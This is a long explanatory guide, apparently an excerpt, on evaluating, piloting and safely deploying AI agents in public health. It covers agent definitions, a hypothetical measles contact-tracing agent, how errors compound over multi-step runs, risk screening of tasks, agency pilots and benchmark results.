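# Agentic AI in public health: how to evaluate, pilot and deploy it safely

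## What changes when software acts instead of advising

Public health protects whole populations from disease and injury, whereas medicine treats one patient at a time. Government bodies do most of this work, from national agencies such as the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) to state, tribal, county and city health departments. Their staff count cases and watch for unusual rises, which is called surveillance. They follow up cases of dangerous infections to learn where a person caught the disease and who else may have it. They also run outreach (such as vaccination reminders), write guidance for clinics and the public, and coordinate the response in an emergency. Much of this work is clerical. For example, laboratory reports arrive in several formats, and staff match them against existing records before making phone calls.

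Computers have helped with public health work for decades, nearly always as advisers. A program raised an alert or ranked a list, and staff decided what to do. An AI agent carries out some of the actions itself. It pursues a goal by choosing and taking several steps with tools, and adjusts its plan to what it finds. A tool is any outside function the system can call, such as a database query, a web search or a messaging service. Health agencies have begun to use agents for desk research. In outbreak surveillance and response planning, the work so far consists mostly of proposals and researchers' tests.

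### From alert rules to agents

The oldest software in public health follows fixed rules. A typical rule compares this week's case count for a disease with counts from the same weeks of earlier years and raises an alert when the count passes a threshold. Anyone who reads the rule can predict what the program will do with a given count.

Predictive models replace the hand-written threshold with a relationship that a program estimates from past data, and they can perform better. *AI Agents and Epidemic Intelligence on Respiratory Infectious Diseases* (Yang, Shan and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison from Weifang, a city in eastern China, in which machine-learning methods gave warning about five days earlier than thresholds did. Unsupervised methods, which look for unusual patterns without labelled examples of past outbreaks, had a sensitivity of 100%, meaning that they missed none of the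 events they should have caught, compared with 71% for the thresholds. The paper's summary of the comparison leaves out false alarms, and a method can reach perfect sensitivity by alerting all the time. Fixed rules and predictive models are both decision-support models, which give a person a score, forecast, alert or recommendation but take no action themselves.

Large language models (LLMs) came into wide use with the chatbots of late 2022. Developers train them on very large amounts of text to produce text, so one model can summarise a paper, translate a leaflet or draft a press notice without a separate system for each job. They also produce fluent false statements. A chatbot only advises, because its text has no effect until a person uses it.

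An agent connects an LLM to tools and lets the model's output determine what happens next. Baydili, Tasci and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, treat prediction, generation and goal-directed action as capabilities that coexist and increasingly work together, rather than as generations that replace one another. A health department's agent might well use a ten-year-old forecasting model as one of its tools. Baydili and colleagues write about clinical diagnosis, but it follows for public health too that evaluators have to assess the whole system of models, data sources, tools and people, because the system can work badly even when the model is good.

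### What counts as an agent

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit and research arm of Congress, explains in its 2025 *Science & Tech Spotlight* on AI agents that an agent goes beyond generative AI, which creates content, in two ways. It can make and adjust plans when the user has not clearly defined the actions a goal requires, and it can interact with its environment to perform tasks. In GAO's customer service example, a generative system can answer a question about an order's status, while an agent can work with other software to process a return. CDC's *Considerations for Agentic Research in Public Health*, a resource for state, tribal, local and territorial agencies on tools that plan and carry out research, adopts the same definition.

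GAO concedes that agentic AI has no universally agreed definition. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University whose 2024 workshop report GAO recommends, considers a system more agentic the more complex its goals and environment are, the more independently it plans and adapts, and the more directly it acts. A program that carries out a cyber intrusion by itself is thus more agentic than a chatbot that advises a human hacker. OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* generally reserves "agentic AI" for several coordinated agents that work for long periods with little supervision. GAO and CDC do not make this distinction, and it so far makes little difference in public health practice.

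Yang and colleagues describe more specifically how an agent works in epidemiology. It perceives its environment, reasons and acts. It perceives by taking in data such as laboratory results, news reports or wastewater readings. It reasons by using an LLM to break a problem into steps; in their example, it checks a spike in web searches for "fever" against pharmacy sales. It acts by calling outside software, for instance to run a transmission simulation or draft an alert email.

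The word "reasons" needs some care. *Mind the Gap* (2026), a comparison of eleven regulatory and industry definitions, found that they attribute deliberation to statistical text prediction and confuse a model's capability with the architecture around it. In that architecture, developers give the LLM a written description of each tool. To use a tool, the LLM produces text in a set format that names the tool and its inputs. The model does not run the tool itself. Ordinary software around it, which CSET calls scaffolding, runs the call and adds the result to the model's next input. The same LLM can therefore serve in a chatbot that advises and in an agent that sends messages, so a department learns very little about a product's risks from the name of the model inside it.

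Product labels are not much more reliable. Gartner (2025), a consultancy, uses "agent washing" for the practice of rebranding chatbots and older automation as agents, and it estimates that only about 130 of the thousands of vendors in this market sell real agents. The exact figure deserves little weight because it is one firm's estimate, but lawyers have noticed the same practice. *Agent Washing*, by Chandrasekhar, Pedersen and Rodel, warns companies about the legal risk of such claims and describes products that turn out to be scripted automation, a search followed by a summary, or a process that involves people but is presented as fully autonomous.

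A buyer can tell an agent from a workflow by finding out what determines the next step. Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, a guide from the AI company that makes the Claude models, defines workflows as systems in which programmers lay down the path in code, and agents as systems in which the LLM directs its own steps and use of tools. Both may contain an LLM and look identical in a sales demonstration. To check, the buyer can run two cases that need different handling and compare the traces, which are stored records of what the system read, which tools it called, what came back and what it did next. Every call in a workflow follows an order or branch set in the code, while an agent handling an awkward case makes a call that nobody scripted, such as a second search under another spelling of a name. If a vendor cannot supply traces, the department cannot run this check or supervise the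 product later.

The test does not sort every system neatly, since a pipeline can have one open-ended step. Researchers also draw the boundary in different places. *A comprehensive survey of AI agents in healthcare* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) counted a system as agentic if it had at least one of four features: steps whose results influence later steps, tool calls selected as the system runs, memory carried between steps, or coordination among several modules. It excluded static prediction and single-turn question answering. By that measure, many systems that Anthropic would call workflows are agents, so a published result about "agents" may come from a fixed pipeline.

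A fixed pipeline can also act. A scripted reminder service with no LLM can text ten thousand parents in an afternoon, and a wrong date in its template reaches all of them. But its owners can list everything it can do and test each branch before they switch it on. With an agent, staff can list the tools but not the sequences in which it may use them.

### A measles report, handled two ways

In an invented example, a county health department receives a laboratory report that a seven-year-old boy has tested positive for measles. The department has little time to act, because a person with measles is infectious from about four days before the rash appears until four days after, and a dose of vaccine can still protect someone if given within 72 hours of exposure.

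Suppose first that the department has a decision-support model. The model uses the boy's age, his school and the local vaccination rate to give his case a high risk score, and puts it at the top of a nurse's list. The nurse reads the report, calls the family, asks the school for a class register and writes to the parents. If the score is wrong, she may lose an hour on a minor case or get to a serious one late. But she still has the report in front of her, and no message goes out until she sends it.

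Now suppose the department has an agent with a standing goal of finding the people exposed to each confirmed case and telling them what to do. For the boy's case, this takes about twelve steps. The agent reads the laboratory report, confirms that the result counts as a case, searches the case register, merges duplicates, looks up the boy's vaccination record, fetches his family's contact details, works out the infectious period, gets the places he visited from the interview notes, requests attendance lists, drafts the list of exposed people, checks their vaccination records, and writes and sends the messages.

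The software does not simply run down such a list. It works in a loop:

1. The goal reaches the LLM as text, together with the laboratory report and the descriptions of the tools.
2. The LLM produces a plan, which may look much like the twelve steps above.
3. It names a tool call, say a search of the vaccination registry under the boy's name and date of birth, and the scaffolding runs the search.
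4. The result comes back as an observation. In this case the registry holds no record of the boy.
5. The LLM revises the plan in the light of that result. Its next output is a search under the mother's surname, and after that a query to the registry of the neighbouring state, where the family used to live.
6. The cycle of call, observation and revision repeats until the agent has completed the task or meets a stopping condition.

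Anthropic stresses the fourth item. At each step the agent needs real information from its environment, such as the result of a tool call, to assess its progress. The guide also describes pauses for human feedback and a cap on the number of cycles to stop a run from continuing indefinitely.

The agent is attractive because it could finish the work before the nurse has reached the school office by phone, whereas the risk score leaves nearly all of that work to her. The agent can also handle the missing registry record. A fixed pipeline would either stop there or continue with a blank field, unless a programmer had anticipated the case.

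Yang and colleagues apply the same idea to whole outbreaks in *AI-driven epidemic intelligence* (2025). The paper defines epidemic intelligence as detecting, verifying and analysing public health threats in time to respond, work that has traditionally depended on manual reporting. An earlier framework divided this work into surveillance, risk evaluation and early warning. Yang and colleagues add decision support and assign agents to all four parts. In their hypothetical example, a virus passes from poultry to people. A surveillance agent links a cluster of social media posts about severe coughs and dying poultry to an unidentified viral signal in local wastewater. A second agent looks up immunity levels and hospital capacity, runs a simulation and estimates that each infected person could soon infect more than 2.5 others. A third drafts a technical alert for disease control staff and a plain-language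 advisory for community health workers. A fourth proposes a ranked list of measures: closing the district's live poultry markets, moving antiviral drugs from the next province and starting fever screening at transport hubs.

The paper says its framework prioritises autonomy and action, but the agents in its story do nothing that reaches the public. They query, simulate and draft, while people verify the alerts and human decision-makers receive the measures as recommendations. Elsewhere the paper calls the agents analytical partners and makes human review a legal and safety requirement. The evidence is also narrower than the proposal. To support the claim that such systems reduce delay, the paper lists five studies. It describes one as a theoretical framework and the others as work on forecasting, reading tweets, wastewater monitoring and anomaly detection. These studies bear on how early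 software can detect an outbreak, but none measured what happens when an agent carries out the follow-up. The invented measles agent goes further than anything in the framework because it sends messages itself.

### How errors spread through a run

The first difficulty is that longer runs are more likely to fail. Suppose a run has *n* steps, and each succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others. The whole run then succeeds with probability *p*ⁿ. In the twelve-step measles run, an agent that gets 99% of steps right completes 89% of its runs without an error. At 98% the figure is 78%, and at 95%, which would be respectable for a single task, it is 54%.

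Checks raise the chance that the whole run succeeds. A check might be a rule that rejects impossible dates, a second query that confirms the first, or a person who reviews a draft. Suppose a check catches and repairs a share *c* of the errors at each step and never spoils a correct step. A step goes wrong with probability 1 − *p*, so the chance that an error remains after the check is (1 − *p*)(1 − *c*). The whole run then succeeds with probability (1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *c*))ⁿ. With *p* at 0.95 and *c* at 0.8, the chance of a remaining error at each step falls from 5% to 1%, and the twelve-step run's chance of success rises to 89%.

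| Chance that one step is right | 5 steps | 12 steps | 30 steps | 12 steps, with checks that repair 80% of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 95% | 89% | 74% | 98% |
| 98% | 90% | 78% | 55% | 95% |
| 95% | 77% | 54% | 21% | 89% |

The same arithmetic applies to a nurse who does the twelve steps by hand. Better models raise *p*, which helps a great deal, but departments will probably give them longer tasks, which raises *n*. Anthropic lists higher costs and the potential for compounding errors as drawbacks of autonomy.

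Real errors are not independent, however, and this matters in more than one way. An early mistake can corrupt everything after it. Suppose the boy in the example has a twin sister who is also ill and already has an entry in the case register, with the same surname, date of birth and clinic. At the fourth step the agent treats the two entries as duplicates and merges them. It then looks up one vaccination record, retrieves one child's interview notes and requests the attendance list for one classroom. Every later step is correct given its input, but because the twins are in different classes, the final list looks complete but omits some twenty-five children.

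The formula still gives the correct chance of a flawless run when there are knock-on errors of this kind, provided that *p* for each step comes from runs in which every earlier step went right. The chance that all the steps succeed is exactly the product of those conditional chances, even if the steps are not independent. Knock-on errors do affect how much harm the other runs cause, since one early mistake can do more harm than several late ones. They also make the early mistake harder to see. Xu and colleagues report the same problem in agents that query electronic health records, where an error in the agent's code can select the wrong group of patients. The faulty query may still return a plausible list.

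Errors also cluster in difficult cases. Suppose that nine reports in ten are routine and the agent gets 99% of steps right on them, but only 59% on the tenth, which involves messy records. The average across all steps is still 95%, for which the formula predicts 54% flawless runs. The true share is about 80%, because the agent completes 89% of the routine cases without error and practically none of the difficult ones. In a health department, the difficult records often belong to people who have recently moved, whose names have several spellings, or who have no regular doctor. An average would not show that the agent fails on nearly all of these records.

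Dependence weakens checks most. If a second LLM reviews the twins' case from the merged entry, it is no more likely than the first to notice the sister. If shared blind spots like this lower *c* from 0.8 to 0.4, the twelve-step run at 95% succeeds 69% of the time instead of 89%. A check is most useful when it draws on something the agent has not already processed, such as a call to the family.

Yang and colleagues call the public health version of this problem circular reporting, in which agents amplify their own signals. An agent issues an alert, a news site repeats it, and another agent counts the news story as a second source. Yang and colleagues want systems to track where each signal came from. This matters for their own design, which alerts human experts only when several indicators converge. If two independent sources are each wrong one time in ten, both are wrong one time in a hundred,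 but if one copies the other, the chance of a false alarm is still one in ten. In the poultry scenario, a mistaken link at the surveillance stage would pass through the simulation and produce a precise reproduction number and a recommendation to close markets.

Separate cases can also fail together. At an 89% success rate, a department with 200 measles reports in a season would expect about 22 faulty runs. Staff could handle these if they were spread over months, but many at once could overwhelm them. For example, if a laboratory changes the layout of its reports, the agent may misread every report from that laboratory on the same morning. An LLM may also take different paths when it runs the same case twice, so one good run is weak evidence that the next will succeed.

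### When the error is an action

In a decision-support system, an error causes harm only if a person acts on it. People tend to accept the system's recommendations, but they catch some errors, and the rest can cause harm only as fast as people act on them. In the measles example, no one checks the agent's work between its mistake in the fourth step and the messages it sends in the twelfth.

Suppose the agent makes the opposite error and mistakes the whole school's attendance list for that of one class. A nurse working from the same list would call families one at a time. By the third or fourth call, a parent would have told her that their child is in another building, and she would stop. The agent can message 400 families before the first one replies. GAO warns that an agent may misinterpret a user's goal. Here the agent could meet the stated goal and still make this error, because an instruction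 to tell everyone who was exposed sets no penalty for telling people who were not.

Some of an agent's actions are easy to reverse. A query changes nothing in the database (though it may expose private data to the agent), and staff can correct a wrong entry in the case register if somebody notices it. But they cannot recall a mistaken text message to parents. Even if they send an apology, some parents will already have kept a child at home or queued at a clinic for a vaccine dose that others needed. If the message mentioned the class and the date, neighbours may have worked out which child is ill. People may also be less likely to trust the department's next warning, even if it is accurate.

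GAO cautions that an agent's mistakes could go undetected without sufficient oversight, and a message that nobody received is about the hardest mistake to detect because nobody complains. The families in the sister's classroom have no reason to call, and the trace shows a completed run with every message on the list delivered. Measles usually takes around two weeks from exposure to rash, so the first sign would be a sick child in that class, long after the 72 hours after exposure in which a dose of vaccine could have protected her.

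## Choosing a task and setting the limits of the agent's role

How much harm an agent can do depends heavily on its task. An agency therefore needs to decide which work suits an agent and which parts of that work should stay with staff.

### Where agencies use agents today

Agents are still a small part of AI use in public health. FedScoop's *CDC releases AI strategy, guidance with eye toward ‘agentic’ uses* reports that almost 10% of CDC's roughly 100 AI uses in 2025 were agentic. These made up about a third of all agentic uses in CDC's parent, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which implies about ten at CDC and thirty across HHS.

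These figures count entries in HHS's inventory of its own AI uses, so they don't show how much work each tool does. Many entries are also at an early stage. According to Fierce Healthcare's *AI use is surging across HHS, jumping 148% at the FDA*, only 35% of CDC's uses were in full deployment. FedScoop's *HHS’s reported AI uses soar, including pilots to address staff ‘shortage’* describes three of the department's agents: a CDC pilot of OpenAI's Deep Research, which researches questions on the web; an agent for freedom of information requests; and an agent that answers staff questions about ethics policies. The last two were not yet in use. None of the three follows up cases or sends health advice.

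Local health departments, which would run something like the measles agent, have much less experience. The National Association of County and City Health Officials (NACCHO) found that only 5% used any AI in 2024, and TechTarget's *CHAI launches AI adoption support for public health agencies* reports that 84% had no plans to use it in the following year. According to NACCHO's release on PR Newswire, 24% of large departments used AI or planned to within a year, compared with 5% of small ones.

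*The State of AI in Public Health* (2026), from the Association of State and Territorial Health Officials (ASTHO), gives newer figures for the states, based on responses from about 40 agencies. About a third used no AI. The most common uses were administration and writing, at 30% each, while 14% (six agencies) used AI for surveillance, anomaly detection or predictive modelling. ASTHO did not count AI agents separately, and because it surveyed different bodies from NACCHO, the two sets of figures do not show a trend.

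There is even less published evidence on how well any of this works. Harrison and Evans (2026) looked for reports of AI that public health professionals had used in practice. They screened 5,400 records, read 155 papers in full and found eight that qualified. Three were about chatbots, two about symptom checkers, two about evidence synthesis and one about forecasting demand for services. Most did not evaluate effectiveness robustly, and the results were mixed. Users found one chatbot helpful, while another was ineffective and risked undermining trust in the organisation behind it.

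The review covers only high-income countries and excludes outbreaks, so it would have missed a study of measles follow-up. Its search ended on 24 July 2025, before much of the current interest in agents. It also relies on agencies writing up their work, so finding only eight reports is better evidence that agencies publish little about AI than that they rarely use it. Either way, a department choosing a task has few results from elsewhere to guide it.

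### What CDC learned from deep research

In ASTHO's survey, 64% of agencies named a lack of guidance as an obstacle, while 39% named a lack of resources. CDC's guidance on deep research tools fills part of that gap. Travis Hoppe, CDC's acting chief AI officer, told FedScoop that staff commonly spend three or four hours reading up on a subject. A deep research tool can do much of that reading. It may first ask the user to clarify the question. It then searches the web in many steps, adjusts the search as results come in, and produces a report with citations.

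After an internal evaluation in 2025, CDC judged these tools well suited to some complex tasks, including synthesizing literature on emerging threats, scanning policies and laws across jurisdictions, scenario planning, and drafting public messages. It recommends them when the question has a clear scope, the sources are open and plentiful, and a qualified expert will check the report before anyone relies on it.

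CDC also advises against using the tools for work that depends on subscription journals or surveillance databases that require a login, which a web research agent cannot read, and for work that would expose personal or health information to an outside product. It advises against them for incidence rates and outbreak models, which need statistical precision and reproducible calculations, and for legal, clinical and ethical decisions, which need professional judgement. A full literature review needs more depth and rigour than the tools provide, and readers cannot tell from a long list of citations which studies a report missed. Vague prompts also make invented or incomplete findings more likely.

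CDC recommends the tools for rapid synthesis but warns against them when time is short. The search is quick, but staff also need time to refine the prompt and an expert needs time to verify the report. Suppose a report takes *m* hours by hand and *r* hours to check, and staff must redo a share *f* of the reports from scratch. The average saving is (1 − *f*)*m* − *r* hours. With *m* at 3.5 and *f* at 6%, an hour of checking leaves a saving of about 2.3 hours per report, while three hours leaves about 17 minutes. The formula assumes that the expert recognises every bad report.

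The 6% comes from the one published result of CDC's evaluation. The HHS inventory, as FedScoop quotes it, refers to an internal study in which "94% of prompts resulted in successful, high-quality reports", most of them within 30 minutes. CDC's guidance gives no methods or figures. Another agency would need to know how many prompts CDC tried, who graded the reports, what counted as success and how the other 6% failed. The type of failure matters because a reviewer can quickly discard an obviously useless report but may approve a convincing one that cites an invented study.

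One of CDC's sample prompts also conflicts with CDC's own advice. Its stated aim is only to highlight areas that need a lawyer's review, but it instructs the tool to determine the legal risks in an agreement and decide whether CDC may accept the terms, which is a legal judgement. An agency that borrows the prompt should change it to request a list of clauses for the lawyer to read.

Deep research is an agent by CDC's definition, but it only reads sources and writes reports, so success with it is weak evidence that an agent will succeed at merging case records or texting parents.

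### FDA's agents for its own staff

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has made agents available far more widely. *FDA Deploys Agentic AI Capabilities for Agency Employees* (Mendez, 2025) reported on 1 December 2025 that all employees could use them for multi-step work in meeting management, pre-market product reviews, checks on those reviews, post-market surveillance, inspections and administration. Use is voluntary. FDA also invited staff to build their own agents in a two-month challenge, and it says the models do not train on staff inputs or on data from the companies it regulates.

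In May 2026, the FDA added custom agents to Elsa, its internal AI assistant, and began connecting Elsa to a new platform that merges more than 40 data sources. Previously, staff uploaded documents to each chat. The agency says its experts verify all inputs, analyses and uses of the output.

FDA's stated limits on its AI tool, Elsa, concern decision-making. RAPS (2025), a professional society for regulatory specialists, reported that Elsa carries a notice that it is not a "decision maker" and that human experts must make all regulatory decisions. Hogan Lovells' *FDA AI tool Elsa 4.0 and HALO unveiled* reports that officials at a May 2026 conference described the approach as "human in the lead". They said that inspectors cannot rely on AI in real time during a site visit and that AI makes no regulatory decisions today, though they did not rule out letting it do so in the future.

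Advice and decisions are hard to separate in practice. FDA uses AI to help pick low-risk facilities for a pilot of one-day inspections, so a wrong classification could give a hazardous facility a lighter inspection. Skadden's *Report From FDLI Annual Meeting* adds that officials acknowledged using AI in connection with warning letters about promotional material, although FDA had said publicly that it did not use AI for enforcement communications. Even if an official makes each decision, the software has influenced which cases and evidence that official sees.

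FDA officials also reported that AI had made the handling of freedom of information requests about 85% more efficient and that AI-assisted redaction, which blacks out confidential passages, was 98% accurate. Neither law firm's account includes the method behind these figures, and both figures concern AI in general rather than agents. If the 98% applies to single passages, a release with 1,000 confidential passages would contain about 20 errors, and FDA cannot take back a trade secret once it has published it. One official, Steven Musser, said that AI may report that 100 papers found a substance dangerous and three did not, without assessing which studies were sound. This limit also matters for literature scans.

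Critics doubt that FDA has enough staff to do the checking it promises. Engadget's *FDA employees say the agency's Elsa generative AI hallucinates entire studies* relayed complaints from 2025, before FDA released the agents. One employee said that "anything that you don't have time to double-check is unreliable." Athni (2026), in *US Food and Drug Administration Shifts to AI-Enhanced Regulatory Review*, argues that the merged data platform lets an error spread through the whole review process, that reviewers may lose skills they no longer practise, and that job cuts (about 3,500 in April 2025) threaten verification. The commissioner and the chief AI officer who launched the agents have since left, and Bilodeau (2026), in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?*, reports doubts about who now leads and governs AI across the agency.

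In November, Bilodeau (2026) reported in *The FDA has over 1k open jobs* that the FDA had more than 1,000 vacancies and was still recovering from the cuts.

### Risk tiers and what they leave out

FDA's list of permitted tasks runs from meeting notes to inspections, which carry very different risks. Xu and colleagues sort healthcare tasks into four tiers by their potential to harm patients:

- **R0:** administrative and operational work
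- **R1:** information for patients
- **R2:** support for clinical decisions
- **R3:** direct intervention or time-critical action

The tiers help an agency decide how much oversight a task needs, but they fit public health poorly. They sort tasks by type and don't directly account for how many people an error reaches or whether staff can reverse it. Merging duplicate records is administrative work and would fall into R0, yet in the measles example a wrong merge left about 25 children without a warning. A text message to parents is information, so it would probably count as R1 whether it went to one family or to 400.

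### Five questions for a public health task

Five questions cover more of what matters to a health department. The first two are about the harm an error could do, the third about privacy, and the last two about whether an agent is worth having. The table applies them to four tasks, including an isolation order, in which a health officer legally requires an infectious person to stay away from others. This screen is based on reasoning and has not been validated.

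| Question | Literature scan | Duplicate removal | Outreach messages | Isolation order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can staff undo the action? | Yes, until someone acts on the report | Yes, if the register keeps both original records and someone notices | No | Only in part: an officer can lift the order but cannot give back the lost days |
| How many people does it reach? | None directly | A few per merge, plus contacts who depend on the record | Hundreds or thousands | One person and their household |
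| How sensitive are the data? | Low, if the sources are public | High: names and diagnoses | High: contact details and possible exposure | Very high |
| Can an expert check the result? | Yes, though omissions are hard to spot | Yes, against the laboratory reports | The wording easily, the recipient list with more work | The facts, yes; the decision itself needs the expert |
| Would a simpler tool do? | Sometimes, for a narrow and regular search | Yes, for most records | Often: an approved template and a mailing list | A standard form can produce the document |
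| Role for the agent | Search and draft | Gather evidence on doubtful pairs | Draft text and list; a person approves sending | At most, assemble the file |

An agency should not add the answers up into a score, because one bad answer can be enough to keep an action with staff. An isolation order, for example, affects very few people, and in a total score that good mark would offset bad ones, even though a mistaken order takes away someone's liberty.

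The literature scan passes most easily, and it is close to what CDC recommends. Its main weakness is that it can miss studies. The expert can check for this by seeing whether the report includes several key papers they already know. If the department wants the same search of the same database every Monday, a saved search with an email alert will do it without an LLM.

Duplicate removal shows why a simpler tool is worth considering seriously. The measles agent merged the twins' records because their surname, date of birth and clinic matched. A fixed rule that also required the same first name would have kept their records separate, and staff could have tested it on old records in an afternoon. Such a rule would miss duplicates in which a person's name is spelled differently. An agent could help with these by searching a second registry and presenting the evidence for each doubtful pair, and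 staff would then decide whether to merge the records.

The potential harm from outreach depends mostly on the number of recipients. If 1% of a list is wrong, a message to 100 families misinforms one, while a message to 10,000 misinforms 100. An agent may save time by drafting versions in several languages or finding missing phone numbers, but a person should check both the text and the list just before the messages go out, since that is the last chance to prevent harm. For a routine reminder with fixed wording, an ordinary mailing system is cheaper and easier to test.

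An agent should not decide on an isolation order. The decision weighs a person's liberty against the risk to others, which is the kind of legal and ethical judgement that CDC does not leave to deep research tools. An agent could collect the test result, the dates of illness and the record of earlier contact, but the officer who decides should still read the original laboratory report, because a summary can omit a fact that would change the decision.

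On the last question, Xu and colleagues set the useful standard that an agent is justified only if its advantage over a strong system without an agent outweighs its drawbacks. These include slower and less predictable responses, more computing and more places where a run can fail. A department should therefore compare the agent with a well-written rule or template, not just with its current slow manual process.

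### Setting the limits of the role

Most jobs combine several of these tasks, so an agency should ask the five questions about each step. In the measles example, the agent can do the searches alone if it is allowed to see the data, because they change nothing in the registers. The merge and the messages fail the screen and should go to the nurse, but the agent still saves her most of the clerical work.

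Xu and colleagues describe a division that suits this arrangement, separating recommendation, authorisation and execution so that an agent may prepare an action but an identifiable person authorises it. In the systems they reviewed, high-risk or irreversible actions consistently required human approval. The agency can record this division in a short job description for the agent, with its goal, the steps it may complete, the steps at which it must stop, the cases it must hand over and the person who answers for the work. "Follow up measles cases" is too loose a goal. If the goal is "Prepare a list of people exposed to each confirmed case, for a nurse to approve", staff know what to test and the agent may not send anything.

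### Starting now or waiting

The strongest reason to start using AI agents is that many departments cannot keep up with their work. NACCHO (2025) reported rising workforce strains in local departments. In a guest post that NACCHO published in October 2025, a vice president of Altarum, a research and consulting organisation, argued that these departments "cannot afford to wait" to build AI capacity and deploy it. Altarum may have a commercial interest, but waiting can indeed harm people. If a department holds off and nobody has time to trace a measles patient's contacts, they may not be reached while the vaccine can still protect them.

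Some agencies also report saving time on low-risk work. In CDC's *Considerations for Generative AI in Public Health*, a state department describes using generative AI to summarise transcripts of planning sessions. By the staff's own estimates, the work took roughly 1.5 hours, compared with seven hours per session for manual review. Staff still checked the themes and quotations. CDC's estimate that its chatbot saves 41,000 staff hours a year is weaker evidence because it comes from an unpublished analysis that relies partly on industry benchmarks.

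The same staff shortage is also a reason to wait. CDC advises agencies to hold off on generative AI when they lack the capacity to review its output, have no clear governance or have not resolved legal and privacy concerns. More than 60% of local health departments had no dedicated informatics staff in NACCHO's 2024 figures. These departments may be the least able to notice an agent's mistakes, even though they may also gain the most from using one.

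Officials have also questioned whether software addresses the most important part of the work. At a November 2026 event covered by MeriTalk, Henry Walke, who directs CDC's Office of Readiness and Response, called for continued investment in the workforce and observed that a vital signal is sometimes a phone call from a clinician whose patient may have Ebola. An agent would help if it freed staff to take such calls rather than replacing them.

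On balance, a staff shortage justifies using an agent only where checking its output takes much less time than doing the work. A literature scan often meets that condition. Because nobody checks unsupervised outreach, it saves the most time and carries the most risk. A department that cannot spare a reviewer should wait and record what would change its mind. Hoppe takes this approach at CDC by asking what would have to improve before a rejected tool met the agency's needs.

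### Planning a first pilot

*12 Things Health Agencies Need to Know About Enterprise AI* (Whiteman, 2026), written for ASTHO, sets out lessons from Minnesota's Department of Health, which uses AI for disease surveillance. The department puts staff before products and recommends having at least one data scientist in the health programme and one data engineer in the IT department before any pilot. The computing itself may cost only hundreds of dollars a month. Leaders should also be able to explain why a problem needs AI rather than a short program or a database query.

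For the first pilot, Minnesota would choose a team that has a task narrow enough to measure and is willing to abandon the pilot if it fails. Budget and influence are poor reasons to pick a team. Leaders should agree before the launch on when they will stop, since reputations and committed money make it hard to stop later. For the duplicate-removal agent, they might agree to end the pilot if staff take longer to review the agent's evidence than they used to take to find it themselves. Minnesota also warns that uncertainty over federal grants can delay a project, so a department should know how long its money will last before it hires staff or signs a contract.

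These lessons come from one department's experience, not from a comparison. Many local departments also could not employ two specialists themselves and would need to share them with neighbouring departments or rely on the state.

PULSE, a national programme that the nonprofit Coalition for Health AI (CHAI, 2026) announced in July, may help smaller agencies. It aims to test generative AI in ten state, tribal, local or territorial jurisdictions. OpenAI and Anthropic donated licences for up to 2,000 staff, and the consultancy Accenture will help turn the lessons into playbooks for other agencies. CHAI planned to start the pilots in autumn 2026 and publish the playbooks in 2027.

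PULSE concerns generative AI in general, so its results may have little bearing on agents. Its five uses are predicting waves of drug use, mapping social conditions that affect health, analysing community feedback, translating public messages, and retrieving clinical data through FHIR, a standard format for exchanging health records. Feedback analysis looks like the easiest place to start, judging by the five questions above. A fluent speaker needs to review translations before they reach the public, and clinical data retrieval raises the most serious privacy questions.

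CHAI intends to choose jurisdictions that differ in size, geography and politics, which should make the lessons more widely useful. But only agencies that apply can take part, and they are probably more eager and better prepared than most. CHAI's announcement also doesn't mention a comparison with current practice or conditions for ending a pilot. Without a comparison, readers of a playbook can learn how to install a tool but not whether it improved the work. Departments that wait for the playbooks can meanwhile improve the quality of their data and build routines for checking output, as Minnesota did years before it used LLMs.

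## Testing an agent before it touches live work

Once a department has written a job description for its agent, staff can test the agent in a sandbox, a closed copy of the department's systems that cannot change the real registers or send messages to anyone. They can use stored or invented test cases. Testing has three layers, and an agent can pass one but fail another. The layers cover what the underlying model knows, whether the agent takes each step correctly, and whether the finished task leaves the records in the right state.

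### What the model knows

The most detailed test of public health knowledge is PubHealthBench, from the UK Health Security Agency. *Healthy LLMs?* (Harris, Grayson and colleagues, 2025) describes its 8,090 multiple-choice questions, which an LLM wrote from 687 official guidance documents. Each question has one right answer and six wrong ones. Human experts reviewed 800 of them and estimated that about 5.5% of the full set were ambiguous or invalid, so even a model that knew all the guidance would score only about 97%.

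The agency tested 24 models. The best three (GPT-4.5, GPT-4.1 and o1) scored over 90%. Five people without specialist training, who could use a search engine and had about two minutes per question, scored 88%. The agency then removed the answer options from 760 of the questions and asked the models to answer in their own words. The best model on this version, o1, fell from 91% to 74%, and GPT-4.5 fell from 92% to 59%. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model that a department could run on its own hardware, fell from 81% to 18%.

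Answering in free text is closer to an agent's work than choosing from seven options. The models lost marks mostly by omitting or contradicting parts of the guidance, and o1's problematic answers often concerned the timing of an intervention. In the measles example, getting the 72-hour window for vaccination wrong would be a timing error.

These scores are outdated, because the models are from 2025 or earlier and developers have released several generations since. Newer models probably do better, but even a perfect score would not show that an agent is ready for live work. The models took the test without tools, so the scores may underestimate what an agent gets right when it can look up the guidance. The test also doesn't measure how an agent applies its knowledge. For example, a model may know the measles rules but apply them to the wrong child. The questions are all in English and about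 UK guidance, so a department elsewhere would need its own. A short knowledge test can still rule out a weak model early with little effort.

Benchmarks from 2026 test agents on whole tasks, and the scores are much lower. *BioSecBench-Surveillance* (2026) has 100 tasks from genomic surveillance, in which laboratories read the genetic material of germs to identify and track them. Each task supplies the files a human analyst would have and stops just before a surveillance decision. Across 16 combinations of model and surrounding software, agents answered between about 14% and 50% of the gradable tasks correctly. In *HealthAgentBench* (2026), which covers clinical work with patient data, the strongest agent used Anthropic's Opus 5.5 and succeeded on 57.3% of tasks. Agents still had difficulty with exhaustive data-quality checks, among other tasks, which matters to any department with messy registers.

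### Whether each step is right

An agent can make a mistake along the way and still produce a correct report. Suppose that the measles agent finds no vaccination record for the seven-year-old boy in its own state, searches a neighboring state's registry, and opens the record of another boy with the same name. Neither child has had a measles vaccine, so the report correctly describes the patient as unvaccinated, and its list of exposed people is also correct. Someone who grades only the report will find no error. But the agent has opened the wrong child's health record, and the next time it confuses two children, their vaccination histories may differ and the report may be wrong.

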